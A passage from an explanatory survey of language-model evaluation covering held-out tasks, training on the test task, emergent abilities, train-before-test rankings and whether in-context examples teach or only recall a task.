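The "realistic" rate may also be too high for MuSR. It comes from beginners' Python exercises, which are common on the web, while the search found no duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data. Duplicating all 125 mysteries at once also made them 5% of the fine-tuning data. The experiment indicates what would happen if long machine-written murder mysteries were as common as beginners' Python exercises.

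Researchers can't do any of this directly with a model whose training data are secret. A project proposal on the funding site Manifund suggests instead writing a new set of questions, publishing half of them, waiting for developers to train on the published half, and testing the models on the private half. This would detect memorised answers. But the private half would have the same form as the published half, so a model with a narrow routine, like Olmo 3 after its MuSR training, would still pass.

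### Withholding whole kinds of task

To detect a narrow routine, the tester has to withhold the whole kind of task from training. Two studies from 2021 made this condition prominent, as researchers were beginning to fine-tune language models on large mixtures of tasks with written instructions. The researchers wanted to know whether these models would also follow instructions for tasks outside the mixture.

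Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, sorted 62 datasets into 12 clusters by type of task, such as translation, sentiment analysis and reading comprehension. They counted a dataset as unseen only if its entire cluster was absent from the training, whereas some earlier studies required only that the dataset itself be absent. Wei and colleagues therefore had to fine-tune a separate copy of the model for each cluster they tested. When they tested natural language inference, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, they also removed the datasets on recognising paraphrases from the training, because they considered the two tasks too similar.

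Their model, FLAN, had 137 billion weights. It did better than GPT-3, a larger model without such training, on 20 of 25 datasets from withheld tasks. Its performance on withheld tasks also tended to improve as the researchers added clusters to the training. This may partly explain why the result differed from that of the MuSR experiment, in which the model practised only one kind of task. In models with 8 billion weights or fewer, though, the same training made performance on withheld tasks worse, perhaps because learning the training tasks used up their capacity. The researchers could have missed this loss if they had tested those models only on new questions from the training tasks.

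In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021), Sanh, Webson and colleagues withheld four kinds of task from a single model, T0: natural language inference, working out what a pronoun refers to, choosing the best continuation of a passage, and deciding which sense of a word a sentence uses. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 withheld datasets, although it was about 16 times smaller.

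The study also directly compares a held-out task with held-out examples. HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage from four options. T0, whose training included no tasks of this kind, had a median score of 33.65% across different prompts. A version also trained on HellaSwag's training questions scored 85.79% on the same test. The lower score shows that the other training tasks had supplied little broad skill at judging what happens next. Someone who saw only the higher score might credit the training method with that skill.

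Part of the gap in that comparison came from the prompts. When Sanh and colleagues removed the instructions and had T0 complete the passage, its score rose to 57.93% with no further training. Nearly half of the apparent deficit was therefore due to performance, in Chomsky's sense, and testing with only the original prompts would have underestimated T0.

Both studies withheld tasks only from the fine-tuning. Sanh and colleagues point out that the web contains many lists of trivia questions with answers, so a base model may already have been trained on some of the tasks. They searched T0's earlier training text for long strings from their test questions and found matches for 9% of HellaSwag. Success on a withheld task is evidence that the fine-tuning transfers, but the task may not have been new to the model.

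### How distant a held-out task should be

The two teams disagreed about what counts as a different task. Wei and colleagues removed paraphrase datasets from the training data before testing inference. Sanh and colleagues kept them, arguing that two paraphrases must each imply the other, while inference only has to hold in one direction. They also cited an experiment in which training on paraphrases made a model worse at learning an inference dataset. They conceded that there is no agreed way to divide language tasks by the skills they require, and grouped theirs mostly by format.

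A tester can use several sets of test questions that differ from the training tasks by varying amounts, rather than rely on a single split. In *OPT-IML*, Iyer, Lin and colleagues (2022) collected about 2,000 tasks in more than 100 categories and tested their models on new questions from the training tasks, new tasks from the training categories, and categories withheld entirely from training. They also searched for strings shared between the training and test tasks, and inspected by hand about 14,000 pairs of tasks in which more than 1% of the test questions overlapped with the training data.

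A model can pass a held-out task with just a template if the task is too similar to the training, and failure reveals little if the task is so different that even a broad ability might not help. The informative results are therefore success on a very different task and failure on a similar one. The most useful finding is how different the task must be before the gain from training disappears.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GDPevo*, tried to build a benchmark whose test tasks are the right distance from its training tasks. They broke business procedures, such as checking invoices, into small rules specific to one company, so that a model could not know them from general reading. Each of five training tasks reveals some of the rules, and each of five test tasks requires a new combination. For example, one training task might reveal that sponsors get priority and another that the company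 excludes anyone on a blacklist, while a test task requires both rules. An agent (a model working through a task in many steps) writes notes after the training tasks and uses them in the test. The notes raised accuracy by up to 16 points.

Zhou and colleagues kept only groups of tasks on which an agent without the training scored roughly 40% to 60%, which left room for the score to rise or fall. They also required the training to raise the score by about 10 to 30 points. This second rule makes the benchmark suitable for comparing ways of learning, but not for measuring how often practice on one task helps with another, because it excluded the groups in which practice did not help.

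When a model is tested can matter as much as how far the test is from the training data. Onda, Bailey and Farrell (2026), in *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned models that match photographs with text. In one run, they trained a model on photographs of birds, then tested whether it could match species not in the training set with descriptions that left out their names. Accuracy on this test peaked at around epoch 20 and then declined, while accuracy at naming the species in the training set was highest at epoch 60. Testing only the final model would have understated what it had learned earlier in training.

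### Whether TrueDetective is a fair comparison

The evidence for shallow generalization on MuSR comes largely from the flat score on TrueDetective. But TrueDetective might require skills that MuSR does not. If so, the flat score shows only that practice at one task does not help with a different one.

The 191 puzzles that Del and Fishel collected in *True Detective* (2022) are much harder than those in MuSR, though the two benchmarks have a similar format. *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), a survey of abductive reasoning (inferring the best explanation of some evidence), gives almost the same prompt for both: read the mystery and return the number of the best option. A prompt in *AbductionBench* (2026) warns the model that the obvious reading of a TrueDetective puzzle is usually wrong. The same paper describes how a 2026 model, GPT-5.6-Luna, attempted a case called "Department Store Murder". The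 model produced many helpful reasoning steps but failed to make the final elimination and chose the wrong one of four suspects. Training on MuSR might improve how a model gathers evidence without raising its TrueDetective score, because it could still fail at the final elimination.

The TrueDetective scores are a second reason for caution. Olmo 3 scored 28.3% before fine-tuning, and guessing yields about 24%, so it could hardly do the task. With 191 puzzles, the observed change of −0.6 points has a margin of error of about 9 points in either direction, treating the two scores as independent. This rules out a gain as large as the 21 points on MuSR, but not a gain of 5 points.

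Suppose the TrueDetective score would stay flat 95% of the time if the model had learned only a narrow routine and, because the puzzles are so hard, 80% of the time even if its detective reasoning had improved. A flat score is then only about 1.2 times as likely with a narrow routine as with improved reasoning. On an easier benchmark, where improved reasoning would leave the score flat only 20% of the time, the ratio would be almost 5. Spiesberger and colleagues accept that their flat scores are weak evidence against transfer, and recommend a related benchmark on which the model already scores well above chance. The modest rise in Qwen3-8B's score also suggests that training on MuSR can sometimes help with TrueDetective.

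Two further experiments would help settle the matter. One is to fine-tune Olmo 3 on half of TrueDetective and test it on the rest. If even that did not raise its score, we could learn nothing about MuSR from the flat result after MuSR training. The other is to test the MuSR-trained model on stories closer to its training data than TrueDetective is. MuSR has a second set of stories, in which the solver assigns three people to two jobs. The same kind of program generated these stories and the murder mysteries, but a checklist of means, motive and opportunity doesn't help solve the job assignments. If training on the murder mysteries improved accuracy on the job assignments, the model would have learned more than the checklist.

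## Giving 56 models the same training before the test

In the MuSR experiment, the researchers did the fine-tuning themselves, so they knew how much practice the model had received. Outsiders rarely know this about commercial models, and the amount varies by developer. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared such models without seeing their training data by giving 56 base models the same practice before testing them. Newer models' lead over older ones almost vanished.

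Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use *training on the test task* to mean any use of knowledge about a test's tasks during training, even if the training data contains no test questions. For example, the developers of Qwen and Olmo 1.7 mixed instructions and replies into the training text for their base models. The developers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their text to look more like question answering, and those of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mixture of text partly based on benchmark results. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider this acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but it means that a difference between two models' scores may reflect how much each was trained on the test's tasks.

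### Newer and older models at equal cost

The study used two benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law and history, and GSM8K has mathematics word problems that take several steps. The models had between 70 million and 70 billion weights. Models that cost more to train generally score higher, so a fair comparison of old and new has to hold the cost constant. The researchers estimated it as

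$$C \approx 6PD,$$

where $P$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of word-pieces in the training text, and $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs). By this measure, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion word-pieces cost about as much as Llama 2 with 70 billion weights and 2 trillion.

They divided the models at November 2023, because developers' technical reports began to mention practices like those above at about that time. They then fitted this formula to the scores:

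$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

- $A$ is the model's accuracy, from 0 to 1.
- $C$ is the computing cost of its training.
- $c_e$ is the value of $\log C$ at which accuracy starts to rise above guessing.
- $\alpha$ is the gain in accuracy for each further unit of $\log C$.
- $N$ is 1 for a model trained after November 2023 and 0 for an older one.
- $\theta$ is the average advantage of the newer models.
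- $r$ is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 0.25 on MMLU because each question has four options.

The full version adds a term for random noise. If an older and a newer model were trained with the same amount of compute, every term except $\theta N$ is equal, so their predicted scores differ by $\theta$. The formula is a simplification because it gives newer models the same advantage at every level of compute, even where older models score at chance. It still accounted for more than 90% of the variation in scores on each benchmark.

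The estimate of $\theta$ was 0.073 (about 7 percentage points) on MMLU and 0.191 (about 19 points) on GSM8K. Developers might have found better ways to train a model for the same money, or given their models more practice at this kind of test.

### The same practice for every model

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned all 56 models. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks. For GSM8K, they used about 600,000 mathematics problems from two public collections. They trained each model for three passes through the data.

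The gap fell to about half a point on both benchmarks, too small to distinguish from zero. Newer models gained little from the practice, as one would expect if they had already had similar practice. Older models gained far more, and some that had been guessing rose by more than ten points. The fine-tuning settings could have favoured the older models, so the researchers also let each newer model use the best of five learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights) on MMLU. This moved the estimated gap from half a point in favour of the older models to half a point in favour of the newer ones.

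Nobody can remove practice for the test from a finished model, and outsiders usually cannot measure how much it has had, but they can add more. If the benefit of practice has a ceiling, enough extra practice brings every model to the same total gain. Suppose practice can raise a score by at most 10 points, and one model has already gained 9 of them and another only 1. After plenty of further practice both have gained 10, and any remaining difference has some other cause. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners accustomed to high altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban training at altitude, and other athletes took it up.

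The correction fails if the models could still improve with more practice. It can also hide real progress. If newer models had learned to solve mathematics problems better, 600,000 further problems might have taught the older models the same skill, and the gap would still have closed. Equal scores after equal practice show that the practice can make up the difference, but not whether the difference was in familiarity or ability. In a separate analysis, the newer models' estimated improvement on GSM8K for reasons other than practice was zero, but the margin of error was about 6 points either way, so some improvement remains possible.

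### Recreating the gap

If practice caused the gap, giving practice to some older models and not others should produce a similar one. The researchers copied each of the larger older models and fine-tuned the copies with one pass through the same data. The copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than newer models had beaten older ones. The researchers then fine-tuned both groups further, which reduced the difference to 0.6 points on each benchmark. They knew practice had caused this advantage because they had created it, and their correction removed nearly all of it.

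The researchers also trained a classifier to predict whether a model was old or new from its training compute and benchmark score. On GSM8K, the classifier was right 73.9% of the time. After the older models were trained on 64,000 practice problems, its accuracy fell to 52.5%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

In a second check, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave the models the questions from ARC Challenge (school science) and HellaSwag (plausible continuations) in both *cloze* and multiple-choice formats. These benchmarks normally use the cloze format, in which the model sees only the question and the tester compares how probable the model finds each possible answer as a continuation. In the multiple-choice format, which MMLU uses, the model sees all the answers with letters beside them and has to pick a letter. The table shows the gap between newer and older models in percentage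 points.

| Benchmark | Cloze | Multiple choice | Multiple choice after equal practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The questions and answers were the same, but a large gap appeared when the models had to choose a letter. When the researchers put MMLU in cloze form, its gap shrank to 0.8 points. They conclude that newer models did better on MMLU mostly because they were better at multiple-choice questions, not because they knew more. Smaller models, for instance, tend to choose the letter A whatever the question.

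This is also evidence against leaked questions as the main cause. A model that had memorized the answers to ARC should have improved in cloze form too, unless it had memorized only the answer letters. Practice on other questions also would not have taught the older models those answers. But the 56 models date from 2021 to 2024, and more recent ones may differ. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some base models now reproduce whole benchmark questions with their reference answers.

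The researchers also tested the models they had already fine-tuned on harder benchmarks, and the correction worked less well on some of them. On MuSR, the benchmark that includes the murder mysteries, a gap of 1.5 points disappeared. On MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the gap fell only from 3.6 points to 2.4, and on the hardest problems of a mathematics benchmark called MATH it fell from 1.6 to 1.3. This may be because the practice did not match the test. MMLU Pro offers ten options, while most of the practice questions had four. When the researchers removed six wrong options from each MMLU Pro question, practice reduced the gap from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was no longer statistically significant. They suggest that the MATH gap remained because its problems contain much more mathematical notation than the practice problems, but they did not test this, and some of that gap could be real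 progress.

### Emergent abilities

Differences in practice also affect claims about how abilities change as models grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a graph of accuracy against training compute, the line stays near the level of guessing and then rises sharply, so nobody could have predicted the rise by extending the line from smaller models. On MMLU, one of the paper's examples, models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better. Wei and colleagues cautioned that the threshold for an ability is not fixed and that better training data might lower it.

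Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured how far practice lowers the amount of compute at which accuracy begins to rise above guessing. They fine-tuned the older models on multiple-choice questions and tested them on MMLU at several points during the fine-tuning. The table shows this amount of compute and how much of the variation in accuracy a straight line against $\log C$ explains.

| Practice questions | Cost at which accuracy starts to rise (FLOPs) | Variation explained by a straight line |
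|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 63% |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 80% |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 91% |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 95% |

With 64,000 practice questions, accuracy began to rise at less than a twentieth of the original training compute. That is roughly the difference in compute between a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights and one with 410 million. On GSM8K, 320,000 practice problems lowered the threshold from 2.2 × 10²² to 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOPs. A jump in accuracy among models that haven't practised is therefore poor evidence that smaller models are incapable of the task.

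The choice of training text for a base model can have the same effect. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes models with 7 billion weights, each trained on 140 billion word-pieces of web text that resembled the practice questions of a particular benchmark. The model whose text resembled MMLU scored 53.0% on MMLU, while the one whose text resembled WinoGrande, a test of language understanding, scored 27.7%, barely above guessing. Both took the same amount of compute to train, so on a graph of accuracy against compute, only the first would appear to have the ability.

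On MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag, the jumps seem to come from the multiple-choice format. Schaeffer and colleagues had argued in 2023, as *Agentic Large Language Models* recounts, that jumps come from all-or-nothing marking. Suppose an answer has five digits. A model that gets each digit right half the time gets the whole answer right only 3% of the time. If its accuracy per digit rises steadily to 90%, its score jumps to 59%, whereas marking with partial credit would show a smooth improvement. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues still found a jump on MMLU when they used the Brier score, which gives credit for putting more probability on the right option. When they used cloze questions instead of multiple choice, accuracy on ARC and HellaSwag rose smoothly, even with all-or-nothing marking. Others attribute most emergent abilities to in-context learning.

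The threshold that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fitted moved to a lower level of compute but did not vanish, although they describe emergence as gradually disappearing with practice. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in copies of three OpenLLaMA models saved at intervals during training. Fine-tuning moved the turning point towards weaker models, and more examples moved it further, but accuracy still stayed flat before it rose. The shift was regular enough that Snell, Wallace and colleagues could fine-tune weak models on different amounts of data, extrapolate back to almost none, and in some cases predict where prompted models would start to succeed, even when that point required up to four times as much compute. This suggests that models below the threshold differ in some way that an ordinary prompt does not reveal.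 They might have the ability in latent form, or only be closer to being able to learn it.

Some abilities do appear suddenly within a single model. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied small Pythia models, with ten versions of each size that started from different random weights. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability that a model gave to the right number stayed very low, then jumped between one saved copy and the next. Larger models made the jump earlier on average, and some of the smallest never made it. The jump coincided with a change in the model's *attention patterns*, which determine which earlier words it draws on at each step. Putting the new patterns into the copy saved just before the jump produced most of the improvement.

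Each of these leaps occurs within one training run, so differences in developers' practice data cannot explain them. But a leap on one narrow task may not make a benchmark's average score jump, because a model may learn the routines for different questions at different times.

### What a score after equal practice measures

Scores after the same fine-tuning show how well models do with that training, not how well they do without it. Before the fine-tuning, every Pythia model scored no better than guessing on MMLU and GSM8K, while Qwen 1.5 looked clearly superior. Afterwards, Pythia, Qwen 1.5 and Llama 2 had much the same accuracy for a given amount of training compute. Someone using a Pythia model without fine-tuning should still expect it to score no better than guessing on such questions, but it is about as good a starting point for fine-tuning as a Qwen model trained with the same compute.

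The fine-tuning was small, as Harding and Sharadin require before counting a fine-tuned model's success as evidence about the original. Three passes through the multiple-choice data amount to about 0.03% of the text the Pythia models had already processed, and three passes through the mathematics data to about 0.2%. For multiple choice, the cloze results also suggest that the practice mostly brought out knowledge the older models already had. No such check exists for GSM8K, and training on hundreds of thousands of mathematics problems could well teach a model some mathematics.

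Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, call what the adjusted score measures a model's *potential*, and recommend reporting it alongside the ordinary score. They took 61 models and 24 benchmarks, and fine-tuned each model separately on each benchmark's own training questions. They then ranked the models on every benchmark and compared the rankings using Kendall's $\tau$:

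$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs of models in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite orders}}{\text{all pairs of models}}$$

A $\tau$ of 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models identically, and 0 means that they agree no more than by chance. Without the extra training, the average $\tau$ was 0.52, so two benchmarks put about 76% of pairs of models in the same order, ignoring ties. With it, the average was 0.76, or 88% of pairs. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For the two mathematics benchmarks, which were supposed to measure similar skills, $\tau$ was only 0.55 without the training and rose to 0.84 with it.

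The fine-tuning might have produced this agreement by making the models more alike. Zhang and colleagues therefore ranked the base models by how well they predicted recent text. This ranking already agreed well with the later benchmark rankings ($\tau$ = 0.78), so the models were in much the same order before fine-tuning. However, the improvement may be somewhat overstated, because they left out six benchmarks on which fine-tuning had odd effects, such as failing to improve more than a fifth of the models.

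After the extra training, a single underlying factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%, and it rose with the amount of compute the model used. The closer agreement between benchmarks helps someone who has to choose one model to fine-tune. But if every benchmark gives nearly the same ranking, it is hard to tell from the rankings whether a model is better at medicine than at mathematics.

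Training before testing also needs suitable training data, because the choice of data can change the score. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small model on 1,000 examples from each of four collections of reasoning problems. Its accuracy on a mathematics benchmark varied by more than 16% depending on the collection.

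Their alternative uses reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training favours those that earn a reward. The model first practises on one question with a known answer, which teaches it the expected answer format. It then practises on the test questions without their answers, and training rewards whichever answer it gives most often. To check whether this only tuned the models to particular questions, Wang and Heckel trained them on half of a benchmark and tested them on the other half. Accuracy on the two halves was almost the same.

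On a benchmark of hospital cases, the method raised the accuracy of Gemma-3-1B from 21.9% to 42.3%. The first step was essential there, because without it another model learned to answer "appendicitis" almost every time, which always matched the majority. The method supplies only one correct answer, so it is less likely to teach a model the subject than training on 600,000 mathematics problems is. A large gain from it is therefore better evidence of a latent ability.

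Wang and Heckel also compared a mathematical base model with versions that other teams had fine-tuned for reasoning. The fine-tuned versions had led by 27 points on average in published results, but most of that lead disappeared after all the models were given the same training before the test. Versions that had been fine-tuned on a stronger model's solutions still kept an advantage.

### Whether answering multiple-choice questions is an ability

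One could object that the newer models' lead reflected a real ability. Answering multiple-choice questions is a class of tasks, and a model that succeeds at it reliably has an ability by most of the definitions discussed earlier. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues themselves attribute the newer models' lead on MMLU to an "improved ability" of this kind. The ability can also be useful. A company that wants to sort customers' messages into a fixed list of categories needs a model that can choose from a list, and an older model that keeps picking the first option would be no use without further training.

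The objection is right about the ability, but it does not justify the usual interpretation of the score. People cite MMLU as a measure of what a model knows, and the cloze results suggest that the newer models knew little more than older ones trained with the same amount of compute. The inference that fails is the one from the score to the ability the test is supposed to measure, which Freiesleben and Zezulka call conceptualization.

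GSM8K is a harder case because solving word problems is the skill it is meant to test, not just the format of the test. If a developer trains a model on many word problems and it can then solve new ones, the developer has taught it that skill. The 19-point lead may therefore have been a real difference in ability, even though the older models could close the gap with training.

The usefulness of such an ability depends on how far it extends beyond the tasks in the test. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* offers some evidence on this. When the researchers chose training text to resemble ten common benchmarks, including MMLU, the model averaged 66.5% on those ten, compared with 64.8% for a model trained on text from a standard filter. But on 39 other benchmarks it scored 44.2%, about two points below the standard model. When they instead chose text to resemble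 the 39 benchmarks, the model scored 65.0% on the original ten, slightly better than the standard model.

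## Whether examples in the prompt teach a task or point to one

Exemplars in a prompt can raise a score as steeply as fine-tuning does. Suppose a prompt contains sixteen film reviews, each followed by the word "positive" or "negative", and ends with a new review. A model that only guessed when given the bare review now labels 90% of new reviews correctly. There are three possible explanations:

- *Recall.* The reviews come from a public dataset that was in the training data. The exemplars make the model more likely to reproduce text from that dataset, including the stored label.
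- *Indication.* The model could already tell praise from complaint. The exemplars show that the user wants this judgement, and in which words.
- *Learning.* The model works out a rule from the exemplars that it did not have before, and applies it to the new review.

Examples in the prompt teach the task only if learning explains the model's score, and even then the effect lasts only for that prompt. More than one explanation can be true at once, for instance if the model has memorized some of the reviews and judges the rest. Researchers try to separate the explanations by altering the examples and checking how the score changes.

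### Changing the labels

A tester can choose each exemplar's label by tossing a coin, swap "positive" and "negative" throughout, or replace them with unrelated words such as "Foo" and "Bar". If only one explanation were true, we would expect these results:

| Labels in the exemplars | Recall | Indication | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Still gives the correct labels | Still gives the correct labels | Guesses, because there is no rule to find |
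| Swapped | Gives the original labels | Gives the original labels | Gives the swapped labels |
| Unrelated words | Stored labels are no help | Cannot tell which word means praise | Uses the new words correctly |

In 2022 Min and colleagues found that giving the examples in a prompt random labels did little harm to performance, which suggested that models were not learning the task from the labels. Examples with random labels still show what kind of text to expect, which labels are possible and how to lay out the answer. But other researchers found tasks and models for which correct labels mattered, as Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024) recount in *Memorization in In-Context Learning*.

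In 2023 Jerry Wei and colleagues reported that smaller models depended heavily on the ordinary meanings of the labels, while large ones could also classify with unrelated labels. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial, 2025) describes similar results for film reviews, where models followed the labels in the prompt both when they were swapped and when they were replaced with "Foo" and "Bar". Neither recall nor indication alone can explain these results.

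Still, the exemplars may have taught the models very little. There are only two ways to assign two names to two classes, so a model that can already tell praise from complaint needs only one bit of information from the exemplars to learn what "Foo" means in this prompt. A stricter test would use classes the model is unlikely to have encountered, such as reviews whose eleventh letter is a vowel.

### Exemplars that bring out memorised text

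Golchin and colleagues tested recall directly. They took 200 items from the training portion of each of four public datasets that earlier checks had suggested were in GPT-4's training data. They gave GPT-4 the first 60% to 80% of each item and had it supply the rest. One item from TREC, a collection of questions sorted by type of answer, began "How many cubic feet of space does a". GPT-4 continued with "gallon of water occupy?", exactly as in the dataset.

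The examples were other items from the same dataset, cut in the same way and followed by their endings. The table shows how many items GPT-4 reproduced exactly or almost exactly, as a range across the four datasets.

| Exemplars in the prompt | Items reproduced |
|---|---|
| None | 11% to 16.5% |
| 25 or 50 | 18% to 63.5% |
| 100 or 200 | 24% to 75% |

Removing the labels from the exemplars made little difference on most of the datasets, so the text of the items brought out most of the rest. This is another possible reason why random labels did little harm in Min and colleagues' experiments.

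The researchers then tested GPT-4 on the datasets' intended tasks, using ordinary examples in the prompt. On three datasets, accuracy rose with the number of examples and correlated closely with the share of items GPT-4 reproduced (0.88 to 1.00). The exception was RTE, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. GPT-4 never reproduced more than 24% of the RTE items, and examples lowered its accuracy.

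These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Each uses only five data points, one for each number of exemplars, and two quantities that both rise with the number of exemplars will correlate whatever the cause. GPT-4 was also more accurate on the items it reproduced than on the others, which is better evidence for recall, but this difference could also arise because predictable items are easier both to complete and to classify.

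Some completions may not require memory. The 75% comes from WNLI, where the second sentence often repeats part of the first with a name in place of a pronoun. After a few such examples, a model could complete "Pete envies Martin although he is very successful" with "Pete is very successful" without having seen the item before. The study may therefore be counting some learning from the prompt as memorisation. This explanation is less plausible for TREC, where GPT-4 reproduced about 40% of the items, because the first half of the question about cubic feet gives little clue that the second half mentions a gallon of water.

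### Patterns made of random words

In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) avoided leaked test items by building prompts from randomly chosen words and word-pieces. They tested ten Pythia models, with 14 million to 12 billion weights, and several Llama models. They used 1,000 prompts for each task and counted an answer as correct only if the model rated it the most probable next word-piece.

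In one task, the model has to continue a repeated sequence. Given the prompt "Category 40 ids node struction Yolk yes Category 40 ids", it should continue with "node", which followed "Category 40 ids" the first time. In another, the model has to copy the word at a certain position in a list. A prompt might be "40 ids node -> ids; Tim crane yes -> crane; total mark Yolk ->". The answer is "mark", because the examples always copy the middle word.

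The table shows the accuracy of three models. The repeated sequences were ten pieces long, and the lists had four words.

| Model | Continue the sequence | Copy 1st word | Copy 2nd word | Copy 3rd word | Copy 4th word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 410 million weights | 99.3% | 61.9% | 12.8% | 23.3% | 62.6% |
| Pythia, 12 billion weights | 99.9% | 77.8% | 22.4% | 29.7% | 90.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 100.0% | 87.8% | 40.0% | 33.8% | 99.1% |

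Memorised text cannot explain the near-perfect scores in the first column. A vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 10³³ sequences of eleven words, and a training set of a trillion words contains at most a trillion of them, so the chance that a particular random sequence occurred in training is negligible. The models must have some routine for finding the earlier occurrence and copying what came next.

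The model may still have learned the routine before it saw the prompt. Names and phrases recur in ordinary text, so copying them helps a model predict that text, and training could easily have produced a general copying routine. The repeated sequence in the prompt may only trigger that routine. The experiment rules out recall, but the prompt could have either taught the model the task or pointed to one it had already learned.

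Copying by position is a better test of learning, because the model has to infer from the exemplars which position to copy. The larger Pythia model did this fairly well for the first and last words. For the second and third it scored 22.4% and 29.7%, about what copying one of the four words at random would get. "Copy the second word" is hardly more complicated than "copy the last", so the model had no general method for working out the position from the exemplars.

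### Why rare word-pieces matter

In 2022 Olsson and colleagues argued that models continue a sequence of the form A B … A with B "regardless of what A and B are". Niu and colleagues tested this by drawing the tokens for the sequence task from different parts of the models' vocabularies. They divided Pythia's vocabulary into 51 ranges and measured accuracy separately on each. The models' tokenizers build their vocabularies by merging the most common strings first, so tokens later in the vocabulary are usually rarer.

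Accuracy fell as the pieces became rarer. The correlation between a piece's number and accuracy was −0.76 for the largest Pythia model and strongly negative at every size. Every model with at least 410 million weights did better on common whole words than on pieces from any range. A general copying procedure would be equally accurate on every piece, so these models' copying depends partly on how often the pieces appeared in training.

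More training and more weights did not remove the gap between common and rare pieces. Between steps 512 and 1,000 of its 143,000 training steps, the largest Pythia model began to continue sequences, and it improved faster on common pieces. Across the larger models, this gap narrowed until about step 20,000 and then stayed much the same. The routine also depended on the form of the pattern. When ten random pieces interrupted the sequence and ten different ones interrupted the repetition, the largest model's accuracy fell from 99.9% to 70.7%.

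The results for rare pieces support only limited conclusions, for two reasons. First, a correlation measures how consistently accuracy falls, not how far, so a fall of a few points can produce a strong correlation. Second, the copying procedure might be general even though the model is bad at recognising rare pieces. Someone who knows how to copy serial numbers will still make mistakes if some digits are smudged. Further training would not help the model much, because the rare pieces would still be rare. Researchers could test this second explanation by giving a model extra practice with rare pieces in ordinary sentences, without repeated sequences, and then checking whether it copies them better.

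### Choosing a rule or acquiring one

Mathematical accounts of in-context learning often treat it as a choice among rules. Suppose training has left the model with a collection of rules $t$. Given exemplars $E$ and a new question $x$, the probability of an answer $y$ is

$$P(y\mid x,E)=\sum_t P(y\mid x,t)\,P(t\mid E), \qquad P(t\mid E)\propto P(E\mid t)\,P(t).$$

$P(t)$ is the probability of a rule $t$ before the examples $E$, and $P(t\mid E)$ is its probability after them. The examples make some rules more probable and others less, but they never add a rule to the collection.

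Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues give an example that fits this account. When a prompt reads "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", a language model can answer 12, because the exemplars add one to every total. Suppose that before seeing the exemplars, the model gives this rule a probability of 0.1% and ordinary addition 99.9%, and that one ordinary sum in a hundred has a misprint that makes the total one too high. Two such misprints in a row are so unlikely that, after two exemplars, the add-one rule has a probability of about 91%. A rule that started with a probability of zero would stay at zero however many exemplars the prompt contained.

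In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) proved that, under mild assumptions, a model whose training text is a mixture of hidden tasks can pick up one of those tasks from a modest number of exemplars. This holds even though a prompt full of exemplars looks quite unlike the training text. They conclude that in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning it. They assume that the task was in the mixture, so the proof does not show whether a model could also learn a task that was not.

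But the collection of rules that examples might point to can be infinite. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) describes networks trained from scratch on prompts that each contained examples of some linear function, such as $y = 3x_1 - 2x_2$. Given examples of a linear function they had not seen, the trained networks predicted its values about as accurately as least squares, the standard statistical method. Even if the examples only pointed to one member of a familiar family, the networks may still have learned from them. A statistician who fits a line to data also picks from a family known in advance, and most people would say she has learned something from the data.

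For this reason, asking how different a rule is from anything in the training data is often more useful than asking whether the examples taught the rule or pointed to it. Lampinen and colleagues likewise recommend measuring how the ability to learn a new task in context depends on that task's relation to the training tasks.

### Tests with formal languages

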